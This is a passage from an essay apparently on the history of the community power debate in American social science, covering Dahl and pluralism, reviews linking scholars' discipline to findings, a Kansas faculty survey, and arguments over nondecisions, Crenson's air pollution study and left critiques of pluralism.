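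Polsby found this history so hard to reconcile with *Who Governs?* that he asked Dahl whether he had gone through a conversion experience. Dahl said the change was gradual. The Moscow trials and the arguments among left-wing officials in Washington had convinced him that the Soviet Union was not democratic, whether or not it was socialist. He had also come to doubt that nationalizing industry was the answer. When France fell in 1940, he gave up the Socialists' opposition to entering the war.

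All these reasons date from before the Cold War, and some of them left him without a political home. He also gained little respectability. When he applied to the navy during the Second World War, he said he had belonged to the Socialist Party, which caused what he called a great "to-do", and the navy turned him down.

Dahl insisted that he had kept his commitment to democratic socialism "throughout all this time" and that readers of *Who Governs?* had often missed it. His later support for workers' control of firms makes the commitment believable. Still, a socialist past does not rule out Cold War influence. Many strong anti-communists of the 1950s were former radicals, and someone who had spent years quarreling with Stalinists might be especially impatient with a theory that resembled theirs.

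### Pluralism before the Cold War

Dahl thought that he had first encountered pluralism as an undergraduate in the 1930s, through a teacher interested in legal theory. Arthur Bentley had already described politics as a contest among groups in *The Process of Government* (1908), and Truman built on Bentley's work. A 2014 review of *Modern Pluralism*, a collection of essays edited by Mark Bevir, describes debates over several kinds of pluralism in Britain and the United States since 1880.

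Charles Merriam, a political scientist at Chicago, had already called for the study of behavior in the 1920s, and Truman was one of his students. The concern with stability also had a source older than the Cold War. Truman and Dahl had seen democracy collapse in Germany, and both served in the war that followed.

The habit of treating American politics as a model of democracy may be the oldest part of the pluralist outlook. In *Imagining the American Polity* (2024), John Gunnell argues that American political scientists have consistently defined their discipline as a science of democracy and equated democracy with American politics. He warns against explaining the discipline's history mainly by events outside it. Erkki Berndtson gives outside events more weight in *The Rise and Fall of American Political Science* (1987), connecting the discipline's worldwide dominance with the rise of the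 United States as a superpower. But he begins his account in 1880, when Columbia founded a school of political science.

Older origins do not explain why pluralism did so well after 1945. John Dryzek's *Revolutions without enemies* (2009) compares several movements to change American political science. A pluralist movement of the late 1910s and early 1920s did not clearly succeed, while behavioralism succeeded and met no organized opposition until after it had won. The earlier pluralists made a somewhat different argument, mainly objecting to the idea that the state had authority over all other associations. But a family of ideas that failed to take over the discipline in the 1920s dominated it by the 1960s, so something must have changed in between. The Cold War is one possible cause, along with the memory of fascism, the growth of the universities, the foundations' money and the invention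 of the modern sample survey.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many historians explained postwar scholarship across the social sciences by the Cold War. Joel Isaac (2007), in *The Human Sciences in Cold War America*, judged that this literature often made moralistic and sometimes tendentious claims about scholars and the state. He recommended connecting postwar trends to developments between the wars and around 1900, which would make the Cold War "less all-encompassing". Other historians have complained that "Cold War" became an adjective used to explain almost anything about the period. Isaac was not writing about community power and did not deny that the Cold War mattered, but his advice suits this case because much of pluralism already existed before 1945.

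### The abandoned chart

The pluralists also had methodological reasons for their views, which can be judged on their merits. For example, whether Dahl's test for a ruling elite is sound does not depend on who benefited from it. Dahl also took his questions from a much older literature. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of him, stresses how often Plato, Aristotle, Machiavelli, Mill, Marx and Tocqueville appear in his work.

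Polsby recalled that Dahl's group first tried something like Hunter's method. They put a chart of people's names on the wall, handed out cards and tried to find out who knew whom. Dahl eventually said, "We're getting mush," and told them to get rid of the chart and start learning something. When Polsby remarked that many people thought Hunter had been treated unfairly, Dahl answered that Hunter "got more than he deserved."

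On this account, Dahl dropped the method because its results were unclear, not because they showed an elite. The story deserves some caution, since Polsby and Dahl were both partisans recalling events from thirty years earlier. They also didn't publish the chart, which would have made the story more convincing.

### Reception, careers and findings

The evidence for a Cold War influence is strongest on how people received pluralism. Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, writes with some sarcasm that Dahl's study solved everything supposedly wrong with the social sciences, because it refuted Hunter and offered analogies with national politics. The American Prospect's *Model City*, an essay on New Haven, connects pluralism's optimism with the liberal consensus of the early 1960s. Yale historians such as David Potter and Edmund Morgan were likewise describing the American past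 as a story of broad agreement.

But the political climate does not fully explain pluralism's dominance. In 1983, long after the loyalty investigations had ended, Manley wrote that pluralism was still the dominant theory of power among American social scientists, even though research regularly found support for its rivals.

The evidence on careers is weaker. Grants and fellowships helped behavioralists, and many pluralists were behavioralists, but the two groups were not the same. Showing that the funding favored pluralist conclusions as well as behavioralist methods would require comparing elitist and pluralist scholars' grants, jobs and promotions.

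Critics could reasonably use one of Dahl's remarks against the findings. He told Polsby that "nowadays" he thought about readers living under nondemocratic governments, and did not want to write in a way that would strengthen their rulers. Cynicism was all right among Americans, he said, but not for people searching for an alternative. That is a political reason to avoid a cynical tone, but Dahl was talking about his writing at the time of the interview, not about New Haven in the 1950s. Wanting to avoid cynicism also does not mean that he misreported who won a dispute over redevelopment.

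The Cold War may also have affected the New Haven findings by limiting which issues came up in the city. Dahl admitted that *Who Governs?* took private enterprise for granted and paid little attention to the limits that state and federal structures set. No mayor was going to take over the city's factories, so Dahl did not study why. In the 1950s, anyone who proposed a takeover risked being called a Communist, which made a public vote on it even less likely. An honest researcher using the decisional method would have found competition over the issues that did come up and had nothing to record about the rest.

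It is hard to say how much this mattered. New Haven was never very likely to adopt public ownership of industry, even without the Cold War, and much of what a city decides has nothing to do with who owns industry. To find out whether Dahl was right about the disputes that did take place, researchers need to go back to the evidence on those decisions, as Domhoff did in the 1970s.

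## Did a scholar's discipline predict what they found?

From the mid-1960s, several sociologists treated published studies of community power as data. They recorded each author's discipline, method and the type of power structure reported, and looked for patterns. Sociologists and political scientists worked in different departments and read different journals, so comparing the two disciplines was a sensible way to look for effects of scholars' surroundings on their findings.

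The idea that a scholar's discipline might predict their findings came from the sociology of knowledge, the study of how people's social position affects what they believe. Karl Marx had traced people's ideas to economic relations, and Karl Mannheim extended the argument to any social group. Hynson (1973), in *Sociology of Knowledge and Its Application for Social Sciences*, urged social scientists to apply the sociology of knowledge to themselves and used community power research as an example.

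### From discipline to method to finding

The sociologist John Walton published two articles on the subject in 1966, one of them a review of 33 studies covering 55 communities. He concluded that an investigator's discipline tended to determine the method, and that the method, in words Rice quotes, "tends to determine the image of the power structure" in the published study.

There are plausible reasons for both steps. According to Dickens and colleagues, sociologists usually began with society and asked how it affected the state, while political scientists began with the state. Sociologists also thought of a community as something that outlasts its members, so they expected to find a lasting arrangement of power holding it together. Robert Lynd, co-author of the Middletown books, wrote in 1957 that organized power exists "always and everywhere". Hunter assumed that every community has a power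 structure, and he called his starting assumptions "self-evident propositions". Polsby, however, insisted that a researcher should presume nothing about the structure of power.

Someone who is sure that a power structure exists will want an efficient way to find out who is in it, such as asking well-informed people, while someone who doubts that it exists will want a method that can show there isn't one.

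The method can then affect the result. A researcher who asks informants for the ten most powerful people in a town will get a list whether or not ten people run it, because some names are better known than others. A researcher who follows a school bond, a zoning dispute and the choice of a hospital site will probably find different people active in each, and may miss bankers who could have stopped all three but had no reason to object.

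Each side saw the flaw in the other's method. According to a summary by L. Vaughn Blankenship that Rice cites, the pluralists complained that elitists assumed a structure existed, limited how many people informants could name, and talked mostly to businessmen. The elitists answered that anyone who studies process instead of structure will naturally fail to find a structure.

### What the reviews found

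The sociologist Michael Aiken reviewed 57 community power studies in 1970. Dickens and colleagues report that he found a correlation of .38 between using only the reputational method and finding a pyramidal structure, with a few people at the top. He also found that sociologists strongly tended to use that method alone.

A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and a correlation of 1 would mean that every purely reputational study found a pyramid and no other study did. If half of the 57 studies had used only the reputational method and half had found a pyramid, a correlation of .38 would mean that about 69 percent of the purely reputational studies found a pyramid, compared with 31 percent of the others. That is a real difference, but many studies still did not have the result expected from their method.

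The link between discipline and finding could be weaker still. If discipline correlated with method at .38, method correlated with finding at .38, and nothing else linked discipline to finding, the two would correlate at only about .14.

Claire Gilbert, who had gathered data on 166 communities, reported a pattern similar to Aiken's in 1968. According to Hynson, the sociologist Hildahl, in a 1970 article, agreed with Walton that sociologists more often found a single dominant group. Even Richard Merelman, a critic of the neo-elitists, accepted in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968) that reputational researchers tended to find elites and decisional researchers tended to find pluralism. Merelman, who later wrote the history of Yale's department, thought most researchers of each kind also started from assumptions that matched their findings, but he named *The Rulers and the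 Ruled* (1964), by Robert Agger, Daniel Goldrich and Bert Swanson, as an exception.

Terry Clark and colleagues disagreed, arguing in a 1968 article that neither discipline nor method was related to the findings. Clark was also collecting evidence on which features of a city, such as its size, industry and form of government, went with concentrated power. If such features matter a great deal, an apparent effect of discipline could shrink or disappear once a reviewer compares similar cities.

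Two problems make the reviews less conclusive than their number suggests. The reviewers drew on the same literature, so their samples almost certainly overlapped, and three reviews with similar results don't count as three independent confirmations. Reviewers also had to sort complicated books into a few categories. Hunter doubted that power in Atlanta formed a single pyramid, but a reviewer whose categories included "pyramidal" would probably have classified his study that way.

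The rule about disciplines also had prominent exceptions. Dickens and colleagues list David Riesman, Talcott Parsons, William Kornhauser, Daniel Bell, Seymour Martin Lipset and Arnold Rose as sociologists who leaned toward the pluralist conclusion. These men wrote mainly about national politics or society at large, so reviews of community studies would mostly not have covered them.

### The Kansas survey

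Few sociologists studied who ran a town, so the reviews could not show what sociologists in general believed about power. To find out, David Dickens, Michael Lacy, Don Landon and Bob Rucker sent questionnaires to 184 faculty members and graduate students in four departments at the University of Kansas, and 104 replied.

The questionnaire had sixteen statements about power in America, written by the four researchers, and five possible answers to each, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each answer earned one to five points, with more points for the more elitist answer, so a total could run from 16 to 80. The researchers then ranked everyone by total and divided the ranking into quarters:

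| Discipline | Most pluralist quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most elitist quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 15 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 27 |
| Sociology | 5 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 36 |
| Economics | 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 23 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 19 |

Of the 27 political scientists, 22 fell in the pluralist half and 5 in the elitist half, while 11 of the 36 sociologists were in the pluralist half and 25 in the elitist half. The economists and philosophers split about evenly. The tables add up to 105 people, one more than the total given in the text.

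The researchers measured the strength of the relationship with a statistic called lambda, the share of wrong guesses that a piece of information removes. Consider only the 63 political scientists and sociologists, and suppose you have to guess which half of the scale each one is in:

1. Without knowing anyone's discipline, your best guess is "pluralist" every time, because 33 of the 63 are in that half. You get 30 wrong.
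2. If you know the discipline, you guess "pluralist" for every political scientist and get 5 wrong. You guess "elitist" for every sociologist and get 11 wrong. That makes 16.
3. Knowing the discipline removes 14 of the 30 errors, and (30 − 16) / 30 = .467.

The relationship is weaker for all four disciplines together. Knowing a person's discipline reduces the errors in guessing their quarter from 78 to 59, a lambda of .244.

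The researchers acknowledged that they had studied one large public university in the Midwest and had not drawn a random sample. They did not think their results justified conclusions about sociologists or political scientists elsewhere. Their sample was also too small to examine several influences at once.

The low response rate among political scientists is another weakness. About 35 of the 40 sociologists replied, but only 27 of the 62 political scientists did, and those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. This probably does not explain the whole gap. If half of the 35 political scientists who didn't reply had counted as pluralists, the pluralist share among political scientists would have fallen from 81 percent to about 64 percent, still about twice the sociologists' 31 percent.

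It is also unclear how well the scale measured a single attitude. Dickens and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds a few dimensions behind many answers, and wrote that one dimension explained about three-fourths of the total variation. But their figure of 71 percent is that dimension's share of the variation that four dimensions explained together. It explained about 36 percent of all the variation in the sixteen answers. One dimension did stand out, though less than the article suggests.

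The "pluralist half" was also pluralist only relative to the other half. Someone who answered "uncertain" to every statement would have scored 48, but the halves were split at about 53, so some people in the pluralist half leaned slightly toward the elitist statements.

Above all, the survey recorded opinions about power, mostly from people who had never done research on who ran a city. By 1976 the debate was more than twenty years old, and sociology students may have read Hunter and Mills while political science students read Dahl. If so, the survey measured an effect of the debate and is weaker evidence about its causes.

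### Training, choice of career or choice of town

Dickens and colleagues thought that academics most likely took their views from their training in a discipline, because discipline predicted people's scores and family background did not. They recommended following students over several years to see whether their opinions moved toward the department's.

Their own survey can only roughly test whether training matters. If it does, people who have been in a field longer should be closer to its usual view. The researchers compared academic ranks, but they combined all four disciplines. Students and faculty both split about evenly between the more and less pluralist halves, though 10 of the 18 full professors fell in the most pluralist quarter. They may have been political scientists who had absorbed their field's outlook, or senior people who were fairly content with American society. Rank had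 a lambda of .218, not far below the .244 for discipline, but the relationship was not statistically significant, and two of the six ranks had only four and six people.

People may also have chosen a discipline that suited opinions they already held. Ricci, quoted by Dickens and colleagues, thought that the disciplines were "staffed by men of conflicting outlook and social persuasion". A student who distrusts the people in charge might prefer sociology, and one who hopes to work in government might prefer political science. The two groups would then differ before their training began.

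The Kansas survey provides little evidence against the idea that scholars' political opinions led them to their disciplines. Parents' occupations and hometown size made no clear difference to the scores, but these are poor measures of the opinions that lead someone to a career. A banker's daughter, for example, may distrust bankers. The survey included no questions about people's political views before they entered their field.

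Neither explanation is necessary if the two disciplines studied different kinds of towns. If sociologists more often picked small towns with one large employer, and political scientists more often picked big cities with strong parties, they could have disagreed even with perfect methods. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a comparison of 39 communities, found that leadership was less centralized in larger places. Michael Aiken and Robert Alford similarly treated a city's size and age as crude signs of how many "centers of power" it had in *Community Structure and Mobilization* (1968).

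But the comparison of 39 communities also found that population and similar characteristics did not predict leadership very well. "Reformism", or how far a city had adopted changes such as a professional city manager and nonpartisan elections, was a better predictor. Merelman thought the choice of places explained the pattern "only partially".

Two studies of Atlanta suggest that he was right. Hunter found a business elite there, but the political scientist M. Kent Jennings later studied the city's decisions and found pluralism. Atlanta may have changed somewhat in the several years between the studies, but the choice of city cannot explain their disagreement.

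Using several methods in one town is a better test because it holds the town constant. The sociologist Norman Denzin suggested collecting data in three ways in every social research project, to compensate for the researcher's own background. When Blankenship used both the reputational and decisional methods in two small communities in New York State, he found "considerable overlap" between the people each method identified. Domhoff's website, Who Rules America, cites a 1963 study of Dallas by Carol Thometz in which the reputational, positional and decisional methods all led to the same conclusion.

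These cases suggest that method does not always determine the result, but they may not be typical. In a small community, few people are available to run things, so any two lists of leaders will share names. In Dallas, businessmen were known for taking a leading part in public affairs, and any method should identify such a visible elite. The two methods are most likely to disagree in a large city where the powerful are less obvious.

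The disciplines may also have been asking different questions about similar towns. William D'Antonio and Eugene Erickson, who defended the reputational method, argued that it measured *general* influence in a community. The decisional method measures influence over particular matters. A town can have a dozen people whose opinion everyone respects and a separate set of leaders for the schools, so researchers using the two methods could name different people and both be right.

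### Why the correlations could not pick a winner

Even a much stronger link between discipline and finding would not have shown which discipline was mistaken. In the earlier illustration, 69 percent of purely reputational studies found a pyramid, compared with 31 percent of the others. If a small elite ran every one of those towns, the reputational studies were right 69 percent of the time and the others 31 percent. If power was dispersed in all of them, the figures are reversed, but the correlation is still .38.

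The source of an opinion does not settle whether it is true. Even if all of the Kansas sociologists had learned their view of power from their teachers, they could still have been right, because teachers often pass on things that are true. A biased researcher can also reach a correct conclusion, although other people then have less reason to rely on it.

The reviewers needed a way to check the methods against evidence that neither side had produced. One possibility was to look at consequences, since a town run by a few people should behave differently from one where many groups share power. Aiken (1969), in *Community Power and Community Mobilization*, complained that scholars had seldom asked what difference it made to a community whether power was concentrated. But researchers did not agree on what the difference should be. Aiken discussed the hypothesis that concentrated power helps a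 community mobilize, and an alternative to it. In a study of the War on Poverty, Aiken and Alford argued that having more centers of power helped. Until researchers knew which was true, they could not use a town's success in starting programs to judge whether Hunter's method or Dahl's had described the town better.

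## How did each side come to call the other's work ideology?

In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the same complaint about the pluralists that the pluralists had made about Hunter. They thought that Dahl and his allies had also settled their conclusions in advance, by looking for power only in open decisions.

Bachrach and Baratz held that power has two "faces", since people exercise it when they win a dispute and also when they keep one from starting. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had written in 1960 that every form of political organization favors some conflicts and suppresses others, which he called the "mobilization of bias".

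Suppose a city's tenants want inspectors to enforce the housing code. New business must go through a council committee whose chairman owns apartment buildings, and the local paper treats tenants' groups as cranks, so the tenants never ask. A researcher who reconstructs the council's decisions will find no dispute over housing and no victory for the landlords. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called keeping such issues from reaching a decision "nondecision-making", and argued that people do it by manipulating a community's values, myths and political procedures.

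The critics' objection was about evidence, and at first the pluralists mostly treated it as a question of evidence. By 1972 some critics were accusing the pluralists of defending inequality, and some pluralists were accusing the critics of disregarding facts.

### The mayor's commission

Bachrach and Baratz applied their argument to New Haven. Mayor Richard Lee, who first won office in 1953, had set up a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to back his redevelopment program. The commission did not oppose his plans, which Dahl took as one sign that businessmen did not control redevelopment. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission, or the interests it represented, might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing they would oppose. In 1968 the legal scholar Jan Deutsch asked who held power in New Haven if Lee would have made different proposals had he expected the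 commission to accept them.

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, answered with facts about New Haven, where he had watched Lee at work and seen him worry constantly about the next election. The commission's silence was only one piece of Dahl's evidence, and by the early 1960s the commission was reputed to be under the mayor's control. Wolfinger also reported that, on a measure based on federal grants, the city's urban renewal program under Lee came to $790.25 per resident in 1966, compared with an average of $53.51 for all cities.

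The program's size, nearly fifteen times the average, is weak evidence about who was leading. Lee is unlikely to have built so large a program by proposing only what nobody important would mind, but downtown businessmen may have wanted a very large one. Both sides were at least arguing about something researchers could check. They could look in the files and ask the people involved whether Lee dropped or redrew plans after sounding out the bankers.

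### Can anyone observe a nondecision?

Most cases offer less to look up. Polsby had raised this difficulty in 1963, in a passage that Steven Lukes quotes at length in *Power: A Radical View* (2021, first published in 1974). Polsby wrote that for every event, infinitely many other things could have happened, so a researcher has to decide which of them matter. He would count outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, and he thought the method used in New Haven had a reasonable chance of detecting these if residents pursued them openly. But he did not want outsiders to choose which non-events were important, because their choice was likely to prejudice the results.

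Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is "not visible to the naked eye", but argued that an observer can still see the grievance and the values and rules that suppress it. Their example came from Springdale, Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's name for a small town in New York State in a 1958 book. The town's school administrators had serious complaints but kept them to themselves, though nobody had ever decided against them. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled issues by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals.

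This example meets Polsby's demand fairly well, because the administrators knew what they wanted and could tell an interviewer. But Wolfinger found evidence in the same book that pointed the other way. When supporters of a proposal in Springdale's Community Club gathered enough backing, the village board usually gave in, because its members feared a rival slate at the next election.

Business leaders can also keep quiet because they expect to lose. Wolfinger cited Delbert Miller's study of Seattle, which used the reputational method to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favored a law banning contracts that require workers to join a union, but they were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed. If silence from fear of losing is a sign that somebody else has power, then Seattle's businessmen were not the powerful ones on this issue.

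In 1968 Merelman named the critics "neo-elitists" and wrote that they were trying to prop up "the elitist Humpty Dumpty". He cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that some possible observation must be able to show a scientific theory false. The neo-elitist theory risked failing this test. It could treat an elite's victory in a public dispute as evidence of power, and the absence of a dispute as evidence that the elite had suppressed one. Even a defeat might not count against the theory. Wolfinger quoted Deutsch's view that an elite would probably be indifferent to most particular decisions as long as the agenda continued to benefit it.

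By 1971 Bachrach and Baratz were easier for Wolfinger to criticize, because they had published *Power and Poverty* (1970), which included a study of Baltimore. They now defined a nondecision as "a decision that results in suppression or thwarting" of a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger objected that this seemed to make every victory a nondecision. He also noted that they counted it as a nondecision when Baltimore's leaders appointed conservatives to municipal boards, and when liberals got the majority on the city's task forces. They even included the main business association's warm support for racial integration, because it widened the split between middle-class and militant blacks.

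Any of these moves could have been a way to head off black demands. But if conservative and liberal appointments both count, it is hard to think of anything Baltimore's leaders could have done that would not. The pluralists were right about this version of the concept. Lukes, who thought the neo-elitists had improved on the pluralists, also found the Baltimore study thin. Bachrach and Baratz had surveyed a sample of the city's residents, an obvious way to look for hidden grievances, but according to Wolfinger they hardly used the results.

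### Consent or suppression

Merelman and Wolfinger had good reasons to say that the neo-elitists lacked a test for whether anyone suppresses issues, but this does not show that nobody does. As Lukes argued, we can't conclude that nobody has exercised power just because it is hard to show that someone has.

A town with no disputes is as hard to interpret as an inactive citizen, who may be either contented or excluded. If nine out of ten towns where people are content with their housing have no dispute about it, and the same is true of nine out of ten towns where landlords have suppressed the issue, then finding one quiet town, or a hundred, gives a researcher no reason to prefer either explanation. The researcher needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

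Pluralists mostly avoided the problem by studying issues on which people openly disagreed, so a town where suppression worked perfectly could look contented. Dahl went further in *Who Governs?*, writing that the variety of New Haven's leaders all but guaranteed that "any dissatisfied group will find spokesmen". Lukes objected that Dahl had looked only at groups that got a hearing, not at those that tried and failed.

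In 1970, Bachrach and Baratz proposed that researchers find out whether the people who seem to do badly under existing arrangements have grievances, including ones they have not managed to bring into politics, and presume that they agree with the arrangements if they have none. Bachrach and Baratz admitted that this rule fails in the hardest case, when everyone appears to accept the status quo, because nobody can then determine empirically whether the consensus is genuine. They wrote that the question might be one for a philosopher.

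Lukes thought they had given up too early. In his view, the most effective use of power is to stop people from having grievances at all, by shaping what they want or can imagine. He argued that researchers could investigate even this, because every claim about power, including Dahl's, depends on an assumption about what people would otherwise have done. In an open conflict, the loser's demands show what that is. Without one, the researcher needs some other reason to think people would have acted differently, and must also identify what stopped them.

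Wolfinger had already considered this approach and thought it would fail. Suppose a researcher has a theory of how poor tenants would behave if left to themselves, and finds that they behave otherwise. Either someone is using power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. This objection is strong if the researcher has only a theory and one town to study, but weaker if similar people with the same problem did act in another town.

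### Crenson and the dirty air

Wolfinger also wrote that nobody, including the inventors of the concept, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. That same year the political scientist Matthew Crenson published *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, in which he tried to explain why many American cities had not made dirty air a political issue. Lukes gives a detailed account of the book.

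Crenson began with two neighboring Indiana cities that had equally dirty air and similar populations. East Chicago passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949, and Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had built and dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party.

According to Crenson, U.S. Steel kept air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary for years while doing almost nothing. People there expected the company to get its way and acted accordingly. One activist recalled that the company's executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head". He thought an open fight might have accomplished something. Gary finally passed an ordinance largely because of the threat of state or federal action, and Crenson argued that even then the company influenced its content without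 taking part in the debate.

Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test the ideas he had formed in Indiana. Differences in pollution and population could not fully explain why some cities took up air pollution as an issue and others did not. The issue tended to do worse where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties also held it back, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few specific favors to hand out. But where industry had that reputation, a strong party improved the issue's chances, since the party could use it to bargain for industry's influence. Cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore dirty air, which counts against the pluralist view that issues rise and fall independently of one another.

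If pollution had been as lively an issue in cities with powerful industries as elsewhere, Crenson's explanation would have been wrong, so claims about nondecisions can be refuted by evidence. He also had good reason to think that people in Gary would have wanted to act, because few people want to breathe poison and similar people in a neighboring city had acted against it.

The evidence that U.S. Steel caused the silence is weaker. Gary differed from East Chicago in its party organization as well as its industry, so comparing the two cities cannot separate those influences. The comparison of 51 cities helps, but for it Crenson relied on industry's reputation for power, a method pluralists had spent a decade attacking. This was less of a problem for Crenson than for Hunter, because Crenson's theory was partly about the reputation itself. If officials keep quiet because they believe a company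 is powerful, their belief matters even if it is mistaken. But the cause could also run the other way, if leaders decide that industry must be powerful because nobody has done anything about its smoke.

Merelman had argued that past and present demonstrations of power are the best guide to what people expect. Crenson thought that in Gary the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough. If he was right, a researcher who looked only for earlier fights would have missed the cause.

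Lukes assumed that people in Gary would rather not be poisoned, as long as cleaner air would not put them out of work. Steelworkers who feared for their jobs might have preferred the smoke. A pluralist could call this preference reasonable, and a neo-elitist could answer that the workers' fear was the source of the company's power. More data on air quality would not settle that disagreement, although interviews could at least establish whether workers had such fears.

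In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) complained that the concept of nondecisions did not separate covert control from a general mobilization of bias. In Gary, U.S. Steel's managers may have kept quiet about air pollution as a tactic, or the city may have depended on the company so heavily that its politicians would have avoided the subject whatever the managers did. Residents breathed the same air in either case, but the managers would be responsible for suppressing the issue only if their silence was a tactic.

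Crenson's method therefore works in at least some cases, and it is most useful when nearly everyone would agree on what people want. It would be much harder to apply to the distribution of wealth, for example, because people with the same income in similar towns disagree about it.

### Pluralism as a defense of the system

Meanwhile, writers on the left had gone beyond complaining that pluralists missed something. Todd Gitlin, a former president of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main organization of the student left, published "Local Pluralism as Theory and Ideology" in the journal *Studies on the Left* in 1965. The title sums up the charge that pluralism justified city politics as well as describing it. The same issue contained Shin'ya Ono's "The Limits of Bourgeois Pluralism". Wolfinger cited both articles as examples of Bachrach and Baratz's influence on "explicitly leftist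 writers".

Ono's essay also appeared in *Apolitical Politics* (1967), a collection of attacks on behavioralism edited by Charles McCoy and John Playford. Another contributor, Christian Bay, suggested that many intellectuals become staunch conservatives because they value free speech and want to preserve the liberal democracy that protects it.

The critics could find the pluralists' approval of the American system in print. Manley points out that Dahl argued in his 1967 textbook, *Pluralist Democracy in the United States*, that having many centers of power tamed power, promoted the consent of all citizens in the long run, and helped people settle conflicts peacefully. Dahl was recommending the system as well as describing it, though he gave reasons that a reader could dispute.

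Petras (1970), in *Aseptic Neutrality*, made more specific criticisms. He argued that Dahl's "value free" approach served to condone inequality, and he tried to show where it had distorted *Who Governs?*:

- Dahl treated the rise of mayors from working-class families as a sign that oligarchy had ended. Petras thought such men could win the office because it mattered less, now that big companies operated nationally and had less use for city government. The Lynds had seen a similar change in Muncie, which had a fairly homogeneous population, so ethnic politics probably could not explain it.
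- Dahl studied who proposed and blocked redevelopment plans, but wrote little about who profited from them and who lost their homes.
- Dahl left out the decisions of private companies about jobs and investment, which most people cared about more than party nominations.

Whatever they thought of Dahl's motives, researchers could check Petras's claims about mayors and redevelopment by comparing the powers and budgets of city governments over time, or by finding out who bought the cleared land. The complaint about private companies is partly a dispute over what counts as politics. Researchers can show that a factory closing affects a city more than a school board election does, but that would not prove that someone who studies elections is biased.

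Petras was not always careful himself. To cast doubt on Dahl's account of an old oligarchy of Congregationalists, he noted that only 26 percent of New Haven's people belonged to that church in 1787. But an oligarchy is rule by a small group, so that figure is consistent with Dahl's account. Petras then described early New Haven as a pluralist society, partly because it had competing parties, which is close to the kind of evidence he found inadequate when Dahl used it for the twentieth century.

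Michael Parenti used the case of Newark, New Jersey, to argue that pluralism had failed the poor. In "Power and Pluralism: A View from the Bottom" (1970) he described conflicts between the city government and a neighborhood group that SDS members had organized in a black area. He reported that Democratic politicians would do small favors, such as looking into a missing welfare check or finding a job for a loyal precinct worker, but would not challenge the welfare rules or ask landlords to repair their buildings.

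*The Post-Behavioral Revolution in Community Power* (Clun 1972), a satire on the critics of pluralism, quotes Parenti's main conclusion in a footnote. Newark had many separate authorities, including landlords, the mayor, the council, the courts and the police, but when poor Black residents made modest demands, Parenti wrote, these authorities "displayed a remarkable capacity to move in the same direction". He thought competition among people with power made little difference to people who had none.

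Wolfinger replied that the group was tiny. As many as 150 residents took part in its activities over thirty months, and then it dissolved. He also complained that Parenti had criticized pluralists for ignoring who benefits from government but presented no data on it.

The group's small size is a fair objection, because small groups often lose, including prosperous ones. Parenti would have had a stronger case if he had compared how the same officials treated an equally small group from a middle-class neighborhood. But discontent in Newark went well beyond 150 people, and in July 1967 the city had one of the worst riots of the decade. Dahl's near guarantee that dissatisfied groups would find spokesmen does not fit Newark well, even if Parenti's evidence was thin.

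### From criticism to ridicule

Pluralists answered the political charge by accusing their critics of starting from their conclusion. Polsby had objected in 1963 to writers who assumed that each social class has "real" interests. If a scholar may decide what workers really want, he wrote, the scholar can accuse them of "false class consciousness" whenever they disagree. No survey or election could then count as evidence against the theory.

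Lukes accepted part of this, agreeing that outsiders should not decide what people's real interests are. He thought the test should be what people choose when they are relatively free of the power in question. For example, he suggested looking at how Czechs behaved in 1968, when the Communist government relaxed its controls. Claims about real interests can then be checked against evidence, though Lukes admitted that the evidence would never be conclusive. Researchers may also never see such a period of freedom in the town they are studying.

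Some critics did lend support to Polsby's accusation. Ono wrote that purely "empirical" and "descriptive" analysis could never clarify the fundamental limitations of pluralism. A sympathetic reader could take him to mean that pluralists had defined politics too narrowly, so that no facts about council votes would expose what they had left out. But he also gave pluralists a reason to think their opponents did not care about the facts. Merelman had accused the neo-elitists of holding a theory that no evidence could undermine, and Ono seemed to think the same of pluralism.

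Neither side's charge was quite right, as the arguments over Lee's program and air pollution in Gary show. Lukes, a radical himself, also rejected the idea that Dahl's decisional method could produce only pluralist results. If the same group openly won every important dispute, the method would identify it as an elite. The method fails when a group gets its way without a dispute, which is a narrower fault than Petras alleged.

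Accusations about motives were much harder to test. Ricci, quoted by Dickens and colleagues, supposed that scholars who wanted to portray politics unfavorably chose the reputational or positional method, while those who wanted to defend politics chose the decisional one. Checking this would require knowing what each scholar wanted before choosing a method, and few left a record of that.

The language had been sharp for some time. When Wolfinger answered defenders of the reputational method in 1962, he titled his article "A Plea for a Decent Burial", meaning burial of the method. In 1968 Polsby went further and questioned whether Domhoff belonged in the profession, dismissing his *Who Rules America?* as "amateur sociology" that shed "no light whatever on how anything works".

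The satire appeared in *PS*, a journal of the American Political Science Association, under the name Arthur Clun of "Pontefract College". Clun congratulated political scientists on reaching the "post-behavioral era", a reference to the new direction David Easton had announced for the discipline in 1969. He wrote that on some campuses it now took courage to utter "a vagrant pluralist thought". He promised not to hold the new work to outdated standards such as logic, agreement with the evidence and accurate citation. The footnotes quoted long passages from Ono and Parenti, with "sic" after Parenti's misprints.

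The joke about evidence was fair to Ono, but none of the twenty footnotes mentions Crenson, who had published his comparison of 51 cities the year before.

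## Why did political scientists largely abandon community power studies?

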